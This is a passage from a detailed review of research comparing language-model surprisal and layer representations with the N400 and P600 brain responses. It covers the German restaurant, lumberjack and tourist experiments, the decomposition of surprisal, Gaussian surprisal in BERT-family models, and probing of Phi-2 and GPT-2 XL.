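Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2026) presented a larger comparison, *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing*, at the October 2026 meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language. It combined eight English datasets, with 492 participants and 58,353 recorded responses to nouns in total. Six of the datasets had cloze probabilities. Surprisal from two open models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, explained variation in the N400 that cloze did not (χ² = 374 and 381).

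This is much more data than 94 sentences, but it is not independent evidence, because it includes the nine-laboratory recordings and Szewczyk and Federmeier's five datasets. Almost half the words in those five have a cloze probability at or near zero, which probably accounts for much of the large χ². Xiao and colleagues report only whether surprisal improves predictions beyond cloze, so cloze may also add something beyond surprisal.

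They also calculated surprisal in two ways, from the target sentence alone and from all the sentences the participant had read up to that point. The longer context explained additional variation (χ² = 21 and 32), and so did the sentence alone. Xiao and colleagues relate this to the way people understand connected discourse. In experiments made of unrelated sentences, a simpler explanation may be that both the model and the readers learn from earlier items what the experiment's sentences are like, including how often they end oddly. At the same meeting, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) reported in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* that larger models fit the N400 better across nine studies but fit reading times worse.

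Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) studied speech rather than sentences on a screen. In *The predictive brain*, published in *NeuroImage*, they recorded EEG and the brain's magnetic fields simultaneously while 29 people listened to a German audiobook. They used BERT and two multilingual Llama models to estimate how predictable each noun was. More predictable nouns evoked smaller N400s.

Their 2025 preprint, which used only BERT, describes the method in detail. The listeners heard about 50 minutes of a science-fiction novel. Kölbl and colleagues sorted its nouns by predictability into ten groups of about 137 and correlated each group's average predictability, on a logarithmic scale, with its average N400. Predictability accounted for 79% of the variation between the groups (r² = .79). This figure is so high because averaging over 29 people and 137 nouns removes most of the noise, so it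 cannot be compared with the single-trial fits in the other studies. The analysis also did not control for how common or how long the nouns were. BERT used the words after each noun, which the listeners had not yet heard, so its probabilities are not surprisal in the usual sense. The Llama models in the published version predict from the preceding words only, which makes them a better match for a listener.

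Kölbl and colleagues did not collect cloze probabilities, so their study can't show whether models predict the N400 better than human guesses do. It extends the link between model probabilities and the N400 to continuous speech. They also found that brain activity in the tenth of a second before a noun varied with the noun's predictability, which they interpret as anticipation. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* offers another explanation for such signals. Neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so activity that seems to anticipate a word may be a response to the words just before it.

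In the university press text reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles*, Achim Schilling, one of the two senior researchers, cautions that similar results do not automatically mean that brains and models work in the same way. His colleague Patrick Krauss considers it increasingly likely that both organize language internally in a comparable way. A correlation with word probabilities cannot support Krauss's view, because models can arrive at very similar probabilities through visibly different steps, as GPT-2 and Pythia do.

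## Semantic association and the P600 in three German experiments

Few readers expect "Before long, he opened the menu" after "John left the restaurant", although menus are closely associated with restaurants. Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2019), in *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension*, used such passages to separate a word's expectedness from its semantic association with the context. They wrote 90 German items, each with three openings and one continuation. Volunteers rated the items and completed them, and 21 students provided usable EEG recordings.

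| Opening | Association with "menu" (1–7) | Plausibility (1–7) | Cloze probability of "menu" | Voltage at 300–500 ms | Voltage at 800–1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant | 6.32 | 6.28 | .38 | 1.12 | 2.01 |
| John left the restaurant | 6.32 | 2.42 | .13 | 1.17 | 3.40 |
| John entered the apartment | 1.56 | 1.93 | .008 | −1.91 | 0.99 |

The voltages are averages in microvolts from three electrodes along the middle of the head. "Menu" evoked a much larger N400 after "entered the apartment" than after "entered the restaurant". The N400 was no different after "left the restaurant" than after "entered the restaurant", but the voltage was 1.4 microvolts more positive almost a second after the word appeared. Delogu and colleagues interpret this as a late P600.

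This is a problem for any account that equates the N400 with surprisal. "Menu" is about a third as likely after "left" as after "entered", which adds roughly 1.5 bits of surprisal, so the N400 should have been larger. Role reversals raise a similar puzzle, but readers of those sentences might briefly rearrange the nouns into a sensible event. Rearranging "he opened the menu" would not make it sensible when he has already left.

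The lack of a significant N400 difference between "left" and "entered" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the predicted size. If we treat the cloze probabilities as word probabilities, Szewczyk and Federmeier's formula predicts a difference of about 0.7 microvolts. The p-value that Delogu and colleagues report for this comparison (.92) implies a 95% confidence interval of about one microvolt on either side of zero, which includes the predicted difference.

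Readers may also have skimmed, remembering a restaurant but not that John had left it. Delogu and colleagues reply that the P600 shows readers noticed the problem. They add that the P600 was reliable in the ten students who judged these passages most accurately but not in the ten who judged them least accurately. However, a response at 800 milliseconds cannot show what readers had noticed by 400 milliseconds.

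### Retrieving a meaning and integrating it

Delogu and colleagues explain their results with the retrieval–integration account, which divides the processing of each word into two steps:

retrieve(word form, context) → word meaning

integrate(word meaning, context) → updated meaning of the whole utterance

The N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of integrating it. "Restaurant" makes "menu" easy to retrieve whether John is entering or leaving, but "menu" is hard to fit into a story in which John has left. The account also explains why "bird" evokes a small N400 after "A robin is not a", since "robin" helps readers retrieve "bird" with or without the "not". According to *A time and place for language comprehension*, five earlier models failed to explain the missing N400 effects because they all assumed that the N400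 reflects the effort of combining meanings.

The "apartment" passages should have produced a P600, since they are the least plausible, but the voltage after them was lower than after "entered the restaurant". Delogu and colleagues suggest that a long-lasting N400 cancelled the P600, because an electrode records the sum of the two. At the back of the head, where the negativity was weaker, both implausible openings produced a more positive voltage. Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2021) examined this overlap further in *When components collide*.

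In *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension*, Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues (2021) built the account into a small neural network with one layer for retrieval and another for integration. They estimated the N400 from how much a word changed the activity of the retrieval layer, and the P600 from how much it changed the integration layer. The network also gave a "comprehension-centric" surprisal, the negative log probability of the new interpretation given the old one. Unlike a language model's surprisal, it concerns the situation described rather than the word.

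The network produced a larger N400 only for the unassociated word, and a larger P600 and higher comprehension-centric surprisal for both implausible passages. In a new experiment, 31 people also read "menu" more slowly in both of these passages. Brouwer and colleagues conclude that the P600 and reading times reflect surprisal. But they trained the network on 160 simple sentences whose frequencies they set by hand, guided by the ratings and completions from the original study. The simulation therefore shows that the account can produce the pattern, but it does not show that people process language this way.

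### The lumberjack and the tourist

Two further experiments varied association and expectedness differently. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021) reports EEG recordings from 40 people who read 120 items, each written in four versions. In one item, a lumberjack either sharpened or ate an axe before he either stacked wood or watched a movie. In the German sentence, "axe" comes after both the verb and the wood or movie clause. The verb determines whether "axe" is expected (its cloze probability is about .65 after "sharpened" and .008 after "ate"), while the clause changes only how strongly "axe" is associated with the context.

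The N400 to "axe" was larger after "ate" than after "sharpened", and larger when the sentence had mentioned the movie rather than the wood. The P600 was also larger after "ate" than after "sharpened", but it did not depend on which of the two was mentioned. Expectedness and association were not fully separate, because "sharpened" is associated with "axe". Across the items, the verb's association with the target word correlated at .85 with cloze probability, so association may account for some of the verb's effect on the N400.

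In the third experiment, which Aurnhammer, Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker published in 2023, 30 people read a story about a tourist with an overweight suitcase. The story mentioned the tourist several times and then had the woman at the check-in desk dismiss, weigh or sign the tourist. The three versions had plausibility ratings of 5.84, 3.69 and 1.42 out of 7, and cloze probabilities for "tourist" of .80, .09 and .02. The N400 to "tourist" was the same in all three, but the P600 grew as plausibility fell.

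The tourist passages challenge surprisal more than the restaurant passages do. The cloze probabilities of "dismissed" and "signed" imply a surprisal difference of more than 5 bits, compared with 1.5 bits in the restaurant passages. A difference that large should be visible in the N400 unless something overrides it. Repeating the word is a strong way to do that, because people process a word more easily when they have just read it several times.

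The experiments also reveal a gap in the retrieval–integration account. "Axe" was about as strongly associated with the stacked wood as "menu" was with the restaurant (6.29 and 6.32), yet expectedness changed the N400 in one case and not in the other. Both results are compatible with the account, in which context can ease retrieval through either association or expectation. But the account does not predict how much association is enough to remove the effect of expectedness on the N400.

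### Predicting a whole waveform

*On the Limits of LLM Surprisal as a Functional Explanation* (2025), by Benedict Krieger, Harm Brouwer, Christoph Aurnhammer and Matthew Crocker, uses all three experiments to test three autoregressive language models adapted to German: GerPT-2 (176 million parameters), GerPT-2 large (876 million) and LeoLM (13 billion). The two GerPT-2 models were trained on the same 18 gigabytes of German text, so they differ only in size. LeoLM was trained on 595 gigabytes, so its results may reflect its size or its training.

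Krieger and colleagues first tested whether surprisal improved a regression that predicted the average voltage from word frequency and position. It did so for both the N400 and the P600, for every model in every experiment, except that the smallest model's surprisal did not predict the N400 in the tourist experiment (χ² = 0.17, p = .68).

A significant fit does not mean that surprisal differs between the right conditions, so Krieger and colleagues also used regression-based waveforms. For each reader, electrode and moment in the recording, they fitted a separate regression:

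voltage = β₀ + β₁ × surprisal + error

They then replaced each recorded voltage with the regression's prediction and averaged the predictions by condition, as researchers do with ordinary EEG data. This gave a predicted waveform for each condition, which they compared with the recorded one.

The regression can change the size and direction of surprisal's effect from one moment to the next, but not how surprisal is distributed across the conditions. If a model gives "menu" the same surprisal after "entered the restaurant" and "left the restaurant", the predicted waveforms will be practically the same at both 400 and 800 milliseconds. If the surprisals differ enough to produce the P600 effect, they will usually produce an N400 effect as well. In the human data, the conditions differ at 800 milliseconds but not at 400, so surprisal cannot match both results.

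Krieger and colleagues corrected the restaurant data for the overlap between the N400 and the P600 before testing the P600. They fitted the voltages with plausibility and association ratings together, then set association to its average for every passage. A P600 effect remained in both implausible conditions. However, the remaining voltage differences are proportional to the plausibility ratings, so testing surprisal against them amounts to testing whether surprisal follows those ratings.

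### What the three models predicted

| Experiment | N400 in people | N400 predicted from surprisal | P600 in people | P600 predicted from surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumberjack | Larger for unexpected and for unassociated words | GerPT-2 large matches well. LeoLM nearly misses association when the word is expected. GerPT-2 fits worst | Larger for unexpected words only | LeoLM and GerPT-2 large match, but add a small effect of association. GerPT-2 predicts almost no differences |
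| Restaurant | Larger only after "entered the apartment" | GerPT-2 matches. LeoLM also predicts a larger N400 after "left the restaurant", and GerPT-2 large a slightly larger one | Larger in both implausible conditions, after correction | No model matches |
| Tourist | No differences | LeoLM and GerPT-2 large predict larger N400s after "weighed" and "signed". GerPT-2 predicts hardly any difference | Grows as plausibility falls | All predict an increase for "weighed" and "signed", but no difference between them |

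All three models also underestimated the size of the differences between conditions. GerPT-2 large had the best overall fit to the N400 in the lumberjack and restaurant experiments, and LeoLM had the best overall fit to the P600 in both. In the tourist experiment, the smallest model fitted the P600 best, so Krieger and colleagues' statement that the largest model captured the P600 best holds for two of the three experiments.

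LeoLM failed to match the N400 in the restaurant experiment because its predictions reflected the fact that people do not usually open a menu after leaving. GerPT-2 matched the N400 because its predictions did not reflect this. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as functional Explanation of ERPs*, had found the same contrast between LeoLM and a different GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

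The models may have missed the grading in the tourist experiment partly because a word's surprisal depends on how probable the alternatives are. The story leads readers to expect that the woman weighed the suitcase, which leaves little probability for "tourist", while "signed" does not point so strongly to one object. LeoLM gave "tourist" a higher average surprisal after "weighed" than after "signed", although people found "signed" less plausible.

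Krieger and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures neither the N400 nor the P600 consistently. They argue that semantic association "contaminates" surprisal, most of all in smaller models. As a result, surprisal explains part of the effect of association on the N400, but not the cases in which association removes the N400 effect. The contamination also worsens surprisal's fit to the P600, which they consider the better measure of "true surprisal", the surprisal a word would have if its probability reflected all relevant knowledge of language and the world.

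The completions that Delogu and colleagues collected suggest that association does influence a word's true probability, contrary to what the word "contaminates" implies. More people wrote "menu", or its counterpart in other items, after "left the restaurant" than after "entered the apartment", partly because an associated word can appear in a sensible continuation. For example, someone who has put out a campfire might pile up the remaining wood. A model that gives associated words a higher probability is therefore partly right. Showing that it raises their probability too much would require an independent estimate of the true probability, and cloze tests with 10 answers per item are too small to provide one for rare words.

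### One signal or two

Michaelov and colleagues had argued that a single measure of predictability, GPT-3 surprisal, accounts for several N400 effects. Their study changed the last word after the same context, whereas the German experiments changed the context before the same word. This removes differences between words, such as length and frequency, and directly tests whether a word becomes harder to process when the context makes it less likely. Michaelov and colleagues had left open whether a good transformer would treat "menu" the same way after someone enters a restaurant as after someone leaves it, and the largest German model treated the two cases differently.

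A defender of the single signal could say that the brain's predictions at 400 milliseconds are cruder than LeoLM's and closer to those of a small model. But larger models usually fit the N400 better, so the defender would have to explain why a weaker predictor fits these passages better. The defender could instead say that people do show a small N400 effect after "left the restaurant", but that 21 readers were too few to reveal it. A larger replication could test this.

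The two-process account allows the N400 and P600 to vary together. *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* explains that the two may be linked from trial to trial within a condition, even when the condition averages differ in only one of them. The meaning built up so far affects both retrieval and integration.

### Splitting surprisal in two

In *Decomposition of surprisal*, Li and Futrell (2024) propose a way to explain why the N400 and the P600 differ while keeping surprisal as the measure of total effort. They suppose that a reader first forms a quick interpretation, which may not match the word on the page, and then corrects it. On seeing "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", a reader may at first take the last word to be "anecdote".

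For a word x in a context c, each possible interpretation w has this probability:

p_λ(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) × e^(−λ d(w, x))

Here p₀ is the probability of w before the reader sees the word, and d is the distance between w and x in spelling and meaning. λ sets how closely the reader attends to the actual word. At λ = 0, the reader ignores the word and keeps the prior expectations. As λ grows, the interpretation becomes literal.

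Levy had shown that surprisal equals the relative entropy between the expectations before and after a word. Li and Futrell divide this quantity at the quick interpretation:

- Heuristic surprise = the relative entropy between the quick interpretation and the prior expectations. The N400 is proportional to this.
- Discrepancy signal = surprisal − heuristic surprise. The P600 is proportional to this.

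Suppose a context gives "book" a probability of .99 and the word that actually appears a probability of .01, so that word's surprisal is 6.6 bits. If the word is "hook", which looks like "book", the distance term might multiply the probability of "book" by 0.1. The quick interpretation is then still "book" with a probability of about .91, so heuristic surprise is only 0.2 bits and the discrepancy signal is the remaining 6.4 or so. If the word is "sofa", the distance term might be 0.0001. The quick interpretation is then almost certainly "sofa", so heuristic surprise is 6.5 bits and the discrepancy signal is 0.1. Thus "hook" produces mainly a P600 and "sofa" mainly an N400, although both words have the same surprisal.

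Li and Futrell took the prior probabilities from GPT-2. They measured distance by the number of letters that differ plus eight times a distance in meaning, and also allowed for swapped words. Since they could not consider every possible interpretation, they had GPT-3 suggest ten corrections for each sentence. They applied the method to six experiments, and the table shows conditions from three of them. The values are averages in natural-log units, with one unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

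| Sentence | Human response, compared with the correct sentence | Heuristic surprise | Discrepancy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hearty meal was devoured" (correct) | – | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| "The hearty meal was devouring" | P600 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| "The dusty tabletop was devouring" | N400 | 4.56 | 0.33 |
| "… an amusing anecdote" (correct) | – | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| "… an amusing anecdotes" | P600 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
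| "… an amusing antidote" | Small N400 and small P600 | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| "… an amusing hearse" | N400 | 4.74 | 0.21 |
| "… which customer the waitress had served" (correct) | – | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| "… which waitress the customer had served" | P600 | 1.48 | 0.83 |

The method mostly predicts the direction of the effects correctly. However, it predicts an N400 effect that people do not show for sentences with reversed roles, and it badly underestimates the P600 when a sentence has both a grammatical error and a noun that makes no sense.

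Li and Futrell also tested the measures on individual trials from three experiments, two by Chow and colleagues and one by Ryskin and colleagues (the storyteller sentences). Heuristic surprise predicted the N400 in all three (t = −2.17, −2.60 and −7.32), only a little better than ordinary surprisal (−2.10, −1.80 and −6.71). The advantage was clearer for the P600, which the discrepancy signal predicted in two experiments (t = 2.14 and 2.79) but not in the third (1.55). Ordinary surprisal did not predict the P600 in any of them.

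This support depends heavily on Li and Futrell's choices. They chose a separate λ for each experiment, from 0.6 to 2, by picking the value that gave a human-like pattern, and they set the weight of eight in the same way. The instructions to GPT-3 also included worked examples taken almost directly from the experiments, such as correcting "devouring" to "devoured" and "hook" to "book". When Li and Futrell used the original correct sentences as the candidate interpretations instead, the discrepancy signal predicted the P600 only for the storyteller sentences. With candidates drawn from similar words and GPT-2's guesses, it did not predict the P600 in any of the three experiments.

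They also report that, for the same surprisal, trials with a larger N400 have a smaller P600 (t between −18 and −36). Slow drifts in the recording could produce this pattern without any effect of language, because a drift that raises the voltage for a second or so makes the N400 look smaller and the P600 larger on the same trial.

The restaurant passages were not among the six experiments and would be a hard test. For "menu" to evoke a P600 without a larger N400, the reader's quick interpretation would have to be a likely word that is close to "menu" in spelling or meaning, but after "John left the restaurant" the likely words are ones like "door". A reader could instead misremember "left" as "entered", but the method only revises the sentence's final word or swaps words within the sentence, so it cannot introduce "entered". The parts of surprisal assigned to the N400 and the P600 must also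 add up to the total, so if a small model gives "menu" the same surprisal after both openings, there is no extra surprisal to assign to the P600.

### When surprisal does predict the P600

Krieger and colleagues cite studies that found more support for a link between surprisal and the P600. Frank and colleagues had found no link in their recordings of 205 ordinary sentences. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023) analysed the same recordings and found that surprisal from GPT models predicted the P600, though Krieger and colleagues report that this held only for the larger models. Frank and colleagues had used simpler models and measured the P600 in a fairly early time window, and either difference might explain why the results differed.

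The link between surprisal and the P600 is also easier to find in ordinary sentences. An unlikely word in a novel is usually both less associated with its context and harder to integrate, so surprisal can track the P600 without showing which of these matters. The German experiments separate association from integration difficulty. Surprisal significantly predicted the P600 in all three (after the correction for overlap in the restaurant data), and failed only Krieger and colleagues' stricter test of whether it reproduced the differences between conditions. Their result is therefore compatible with De Varda's.

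Xu, Nakanishi and Coulson (2024) compared critical words in jokes with control words and found that a word's similarity in meaning to its context best explained both the N400 and the P600. Jokes evoked larger responses than surprisal and similarity together could explain. If the P600 follows similarity in jokes, its insensitivity to the stacked wood and the movie may not hold for every kind of text.

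Krieger and colleagues suggest looking for the two responses in different layers of a language model instead of in its final probabilities. The earlier layers, which are closer to the individual word, might correspond to retrieval and the N400, and the later layers to integration and the P600.

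## Which layers register morphosyntactic, semantic and commonsense anomalies

Looking for the N400 and the P600 in different layers, as Krieger and colleagues suggest, requires a measure of how each layer responds to an odd word. Ordinary surprisal is a single number from the last layer, and it can be the same for different kinds of anomaly. "The cats won't eating the food that Mary gives them" is ungrammatical and "The cats won't bake the food that Mary gives them" makes no sense, but a model could give "eating" and "bake" the same low probability. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) instead measured how unusual each token's vector is at every layer, and compared morphosyntactic, semantic and commonsense anomalies.

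### Gaussian surprisal

The method needs a sample of ordinary text but no examples of errors. For one layer of a model, it has four steps:

1. Run 1,000 sentences (about 15,000 tokens) from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, through the model and keep every token's vector at that layer.
2. Calculate the mean of these vectors, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number in the vector varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Together they define a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions.
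3. Run a new sentence through the model and score each token's vector y by its negative log density under that Gaussian, G(y) = −ln p(y | μ, Σ).
4. Add up the scores of all the tokens in the sentence.

Li and colleagues applied this to the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a 2019 model that learns to predict the tokens of a text in shuffled orders. Each vector contains 768 numbers. They also scored "layer 0", a token's vector before the model takes context into account.

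The score depends only on how far a vector lies from the centre of the Gaussian:

G(y) = ½ d² + constant, where d = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ))

The constant is the same for every token at a given layer. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far a vector is from the mean relative to how much ordinary vectors vary in that direction. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, which varied independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A vector 10 units from the mean in only the first number would have a distance of 10, and one 10 units away in only the second would have a distance of 1. Their scores would be 50 and 0.5 above the constant.

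Gaussian surprisal, which Li and colleagues call surprisal, is based on a probability density rather than the probability of a word. A density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. Doubling every number in every vector would add about 532 to each token's score without changing the differences between scores. Unlike ordinary surprisal, Gaussian surprisal is computed after the model has processed the word and the text on both sides of it. A rare word can therefore have a high Gaussian surprisal even where it is the only possible continuation.

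### The surprisal gap

Scores at different layers have different scales, so Li and colleagues compare layers using the surprisal gap:

surprisal gap = mean of (G of anomalous sentence − G of control) ÷ standard deviation of the same differences

Suppose that at one layer four anomalous sentences score 10, 30, 10 and 30 higher than their controls. The mean difference is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, so the gap is 2. At another layer the differences are 50, −30, 50 and −30. These are at least as large in magnitude, but their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 40, so the gap is only 0.25. If the differences are normally distributed, a gap of 1 means the anomalous sentence scores higher in about 84% of pairs, and a gap of 0 means it scores higher in half.

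Because the token scores are added up, a sentence's total can change when the tokenizer splits an anomalous word into more tokens, regardless of the anomaly itself. Changing one word in these models also alters the vectors of all the others, so every other word contributes to the difference in totals. Li and colleagues tried using only the highest-scoring token in each sentence, but that worked less well.

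### Validation on BLiMP

To check that the method detects errors, Li and colleagues used BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. Each pair has an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The 67,000 pairs were generated from 67 templates, 1,000 from each, and cover about a dozen areas of English grammar. Researchers usually count a model as correct on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Li and colleagues counted their method as correct if the unacceptable sentence had the higher total Gaussian surprisal.

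By this measure, RoBERTa was right on 83.0% of pairs at layer 11, its best layer. The best score in the original BLiMP study was 80.1%, from GPT-2's sentence probabilities. A larger RoBERTa had reached 86.5% using word probabilities. BERT did best at layer 9 and XLNet at layer 6. Accuracy fell sharply at the last layer in all three models, probably because that layer specializes in predicting words.

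Accuracy depends on the kind of text the Gaussian is fitted to. It was 84.0% when Li and colleagues used fiction and 79.5% when they used transcribed speech. Ignoring the correlations between the numbers in a vector lowered accuracy to 75.5%, while using eight Gaussians instead of one raised it only to 84.9%. Fitting to more than 1,000 sentences brought no improvement.

Li and colleagues also ran 5,000 other sentences through the models and compared each token's score with how common the token is. In the low layers, Gaussian surprisal mostly tracked rarity, so a high score there may show only that a token is rare. Common tokens had vectors near the centre of the distribution and rare ones near the edge. The relationship between surprisal and rarity weakened towards the upper layers and disappeared in XLNet, though Li and colleagues do not know why it weakens.

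### Twelve tasks

Li and colleagues divided anomalies into three types and assembled twelve sets of sentence pairs. They acknowledge that linguists have no agreed way to separate ungrammatical sentences from senseless ones, so they defined each type narrowly. A morphosyntactic anomaly is a word with the wrong inflectional ending. A semantic anomaly gives a verb a subject or object it doesn't allow. A commonsense anomaly is an acceptable sentence about something atypical.

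Three sets come from BLiMP and nine from published experiments. Other researchers had already tested language models on the sentences from Federmeier and Kutas, Chow and colleagues, Urbach and Kutas, and Osterhout and Mobley. The rest of the nine come from Osterhout and Nicol (1999), Pylkkänen and McElree (2007), and Warren and colleagues (2015). The table compares Gaussian surprisal at RoBERTa's layer 11 with the probabilities that RoBERTa gives the two words when it fills in a blank.

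| Type | Source | Control / anomalous sentence | Gaussian surprisal correct | Word probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic | BLiMP | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Morphosyntactic | BLiMP | Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Morphosyntactic | Osterhout and Nicol | The cats won't eat / eating the food | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic | BLiMP | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | 76.7% | 75.4% |
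| Semantic | Pylkkänen and McElree | The pilot flew / amazed the airplane | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Semantic | Warren and colleagues | Corey's hamster explored / entertained a nearby backpack | 94.4% | 100% |
| Semantic | Osterhout and Nicol | The cats won't eat / bake the food | 84.1% | 100% |
| Semantic | Osterhout and Mobley | The plane sailed through the air and landed / laughed | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| Commonsense | Warren and colleagues | Corey's hamster explored / lifted a nearby backpack | 75.0% | 45.0% |
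| Commonsense | Federmeier and Kutas | She was getting to be really good at chess / monopoly | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| Commonsense | Chow and colleagues | which customer the waitress / which waitress the customer had served | 43.2% | – |
| Commonsense | Urbach and Kutas | Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs | 48.5% | 93.9% |

In RoBERTa, the surprisal gap appeared at layers 3–4 for morphosyntactic anomalies and at layer 9 or above for most semantic ones. For commonsense anomalies it stayed near zero at every layer. Yet RoBERTa's output gave the right word a higher probability in 87.5% of Federmeier and Kutas's commonsense pairs and 93.9% of Urbach and Kutas's. Li and colleagues conclude that language models use different mechanisms for different types of anomaly.

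The percentages in the table are based on about 70% of the original pairs, because Li and colleagues left out any pair in which either word was missing from any model's vocabulary, to make the comparison fair. Judging from the reported accuracies, 87.5% is 21 out of 24 pairs and 93.9% is 62 out of 66. They did not calculate word probabilities for Chow's sentences, because those differ in more than one word.

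Warren's commonsense pairs show the reverse pattern. Word probabilities did no better than chance, possibly because neither "explored" nor "lifted" is likely there. Gaussian surprisal was right in 75% of pairs, apparently 15 of 20, which is better than chance by Li and colleagues' own test. The finding that no layer registers commonsense anomalies therefore describes the general pattern in RoBERTa, and this small set may be an exception.

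### What the difference between layers could mean

Part of the difference between layers 3 and 9 may come from how the pairs are built. "Disgust" and "disgusts" are forms of one word, so their vectors differ little apart from the effect of the error. Replacing "landed" with "laughed" also changes the word's frequency and topic. In the low layers, where frequency matters most, these changes will make the score differences vary widely from pair to pair, which increases the standard deviation and so reduces the surprisal gap. As the influence of frequency fades in higher layers, the same average difference would produce a larger gap. The first eight layers could therefore register semantic anomalies without showing a clear gap.

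The lack of a gap for commonsense anomalies is less surprising given that the Gaussian represents ordinary text, which is full of unlikely events. A vector for "sheriffs" after "Prosecutors accuse" therefore has no obvious reason to be unusual. The sets are also small. With 34 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a measured gap of zero extends about a third of a standard deviation on either side, and with 120 pairs about half that.

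Pylkkänen and McElree's semantic set does not fit the pattern. Its pairs, such as "flew" and "amazed", produced a gap in the early layers, as the morphosyntactic pairs did. Li and colleagues suggest that the relevant distinction may not be between syntax and semantics. Frequency could also produce an early gap if the anomalous verbs in this set were rarer than the control verbs, although psycholinguists usually try to control for it.

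The results from the other two models are a bigger problem for the conclusion about mechanisms. In BERT and XLNet, only the morphosyntactic anomalies produced a surprisal gap. Yet BERT's word probabilities were right on 79% to 100% of the pairs in each semantic set, almost the same as RoBERTa's. Two models can therefore detect semantic anomalies about equally well through their word probabilities, even when only one represents them with unusual vectors. The layer at which a gap appears may depend more on how a model arranges its vectors than on when it detects an error.

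### The comparison with the N400 and P600

Li and colleagues used the sentences from the psycholinguistic experiments but not the brain data, so any parallel between layers and brain responses is an analogy. They warn that their division by layer may turn out to have exceptions, as the early division between the N400 and the P600 did.

The order also does not match. The N400 comes before the P600, so if layers corresponded to time, semantic anomalies should appear in earlier layers than grammatical ones, but in RoBERTa they appear later. The three types of anomaly do not correspond neatly to human responses either. Atypical objects such as "sheriffs" evoke a larger N400 than typical ones, while reversing the roles of the waitress and the customer hardly affects it. Li and colleagues class both as commonsense anomalies and found no gap for either.

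### Semantic anomalies in Phi-2

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (*In Machina N400*, 2025) looked for the layers that register semantic anomalies in Phi-2, an autoregressive Microsoft model with 32 layers and 2.7 billion parameters. They generated 1,520 sentences from one template, half of them with an impossible last word, such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight" instead of "bread".

At each layer they trained a linear classifier to tell impossible sentences from plausible ones, and tested it on held-out sentences. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen impossible sentence above a randomly chosen plausible one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was reliably above chance only at layers 18–30 and peaked at 0.723 at layer 22.

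These layers lie between 56% and 94% of the way through the model, a range that includes layer 9 of 12, where semantic anomalies emerged in RoBERTa. But Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave the classifier only one number per sentence, the average of all the values in all its token vectors. They also tried the median, the variance and two other summaries of the same values, which did not help. Because Phi-2 processes text from left to right, the vectors for "The baker near the school bakes" are the same in both sentences of a pair, and averaging over the sentence dilutes the difference at the end. A classifier that used the whole vector of the last word might succeed at earlier layers.

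The template causes the opposite problem. The impossible word always comes last, and the sentences come from a fixed list that gives each profession one verb, one expected object and one impossible object. The same nouns can therefore appear in both training and test sentences, so a classifier might learn to recognize "sunlight" rather than the anomaly. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou mention both problems and recommend testing new sentences and other models.

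They also measured how many dimensions the vectors effectively occupy, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ sum of squared eigenvalues

Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one independent direction. Ten equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 10, and one dominant eigenvalue gives a ratio near 1. Impossible sentences had a slightly higher ratio in layers 1–6, by at most 1.9 dimensions, and a lower ratio after about layer 12. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare this pattern with an early, diffuse brain response to anomalies and a later, more focused one. They report no test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

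They see their results as consistent with theories that readers work out a sentence's grammar before its meaning. Those theories draw on a negative brain response to some grammatical errors that begins 100 to 300 milliseconds after the word, before the N400. However, the study tested no grammatical errors, so it cannot show which kind of anomaly Phi-2 registers first.

### Form and meaning in larger models

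In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers to classify BLiMP sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from the vector of the last token. They noted the first layer whose classifier scored within 1% of the best one. On average this took about 14 layers for syntax (such as word order in questions), 16 for morphology (such as "disgust" and "disgusts") and 20 for errors that involve both meaning and syntax (such as "The truck has ever tipped over").

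Morphology emerged a third of the way through the model, close to layers 3–4 of 12 in RoBERTa, but slightly later than syntax. More complex sentences needed more layers (r = .58), so sentence complexity may explain part of the difference between the categories.

He and colleagues also found that averaging GloVe word vectors, which ignores word order, was enough to score above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 BLiMP tasks. A classifier trained on those tasks can learn which words tend to appear in the unacceptable sentences, so they excluded the tasks from the layer analysis. Gaussian surprisal avoids this problem because it does not use labelled errors.

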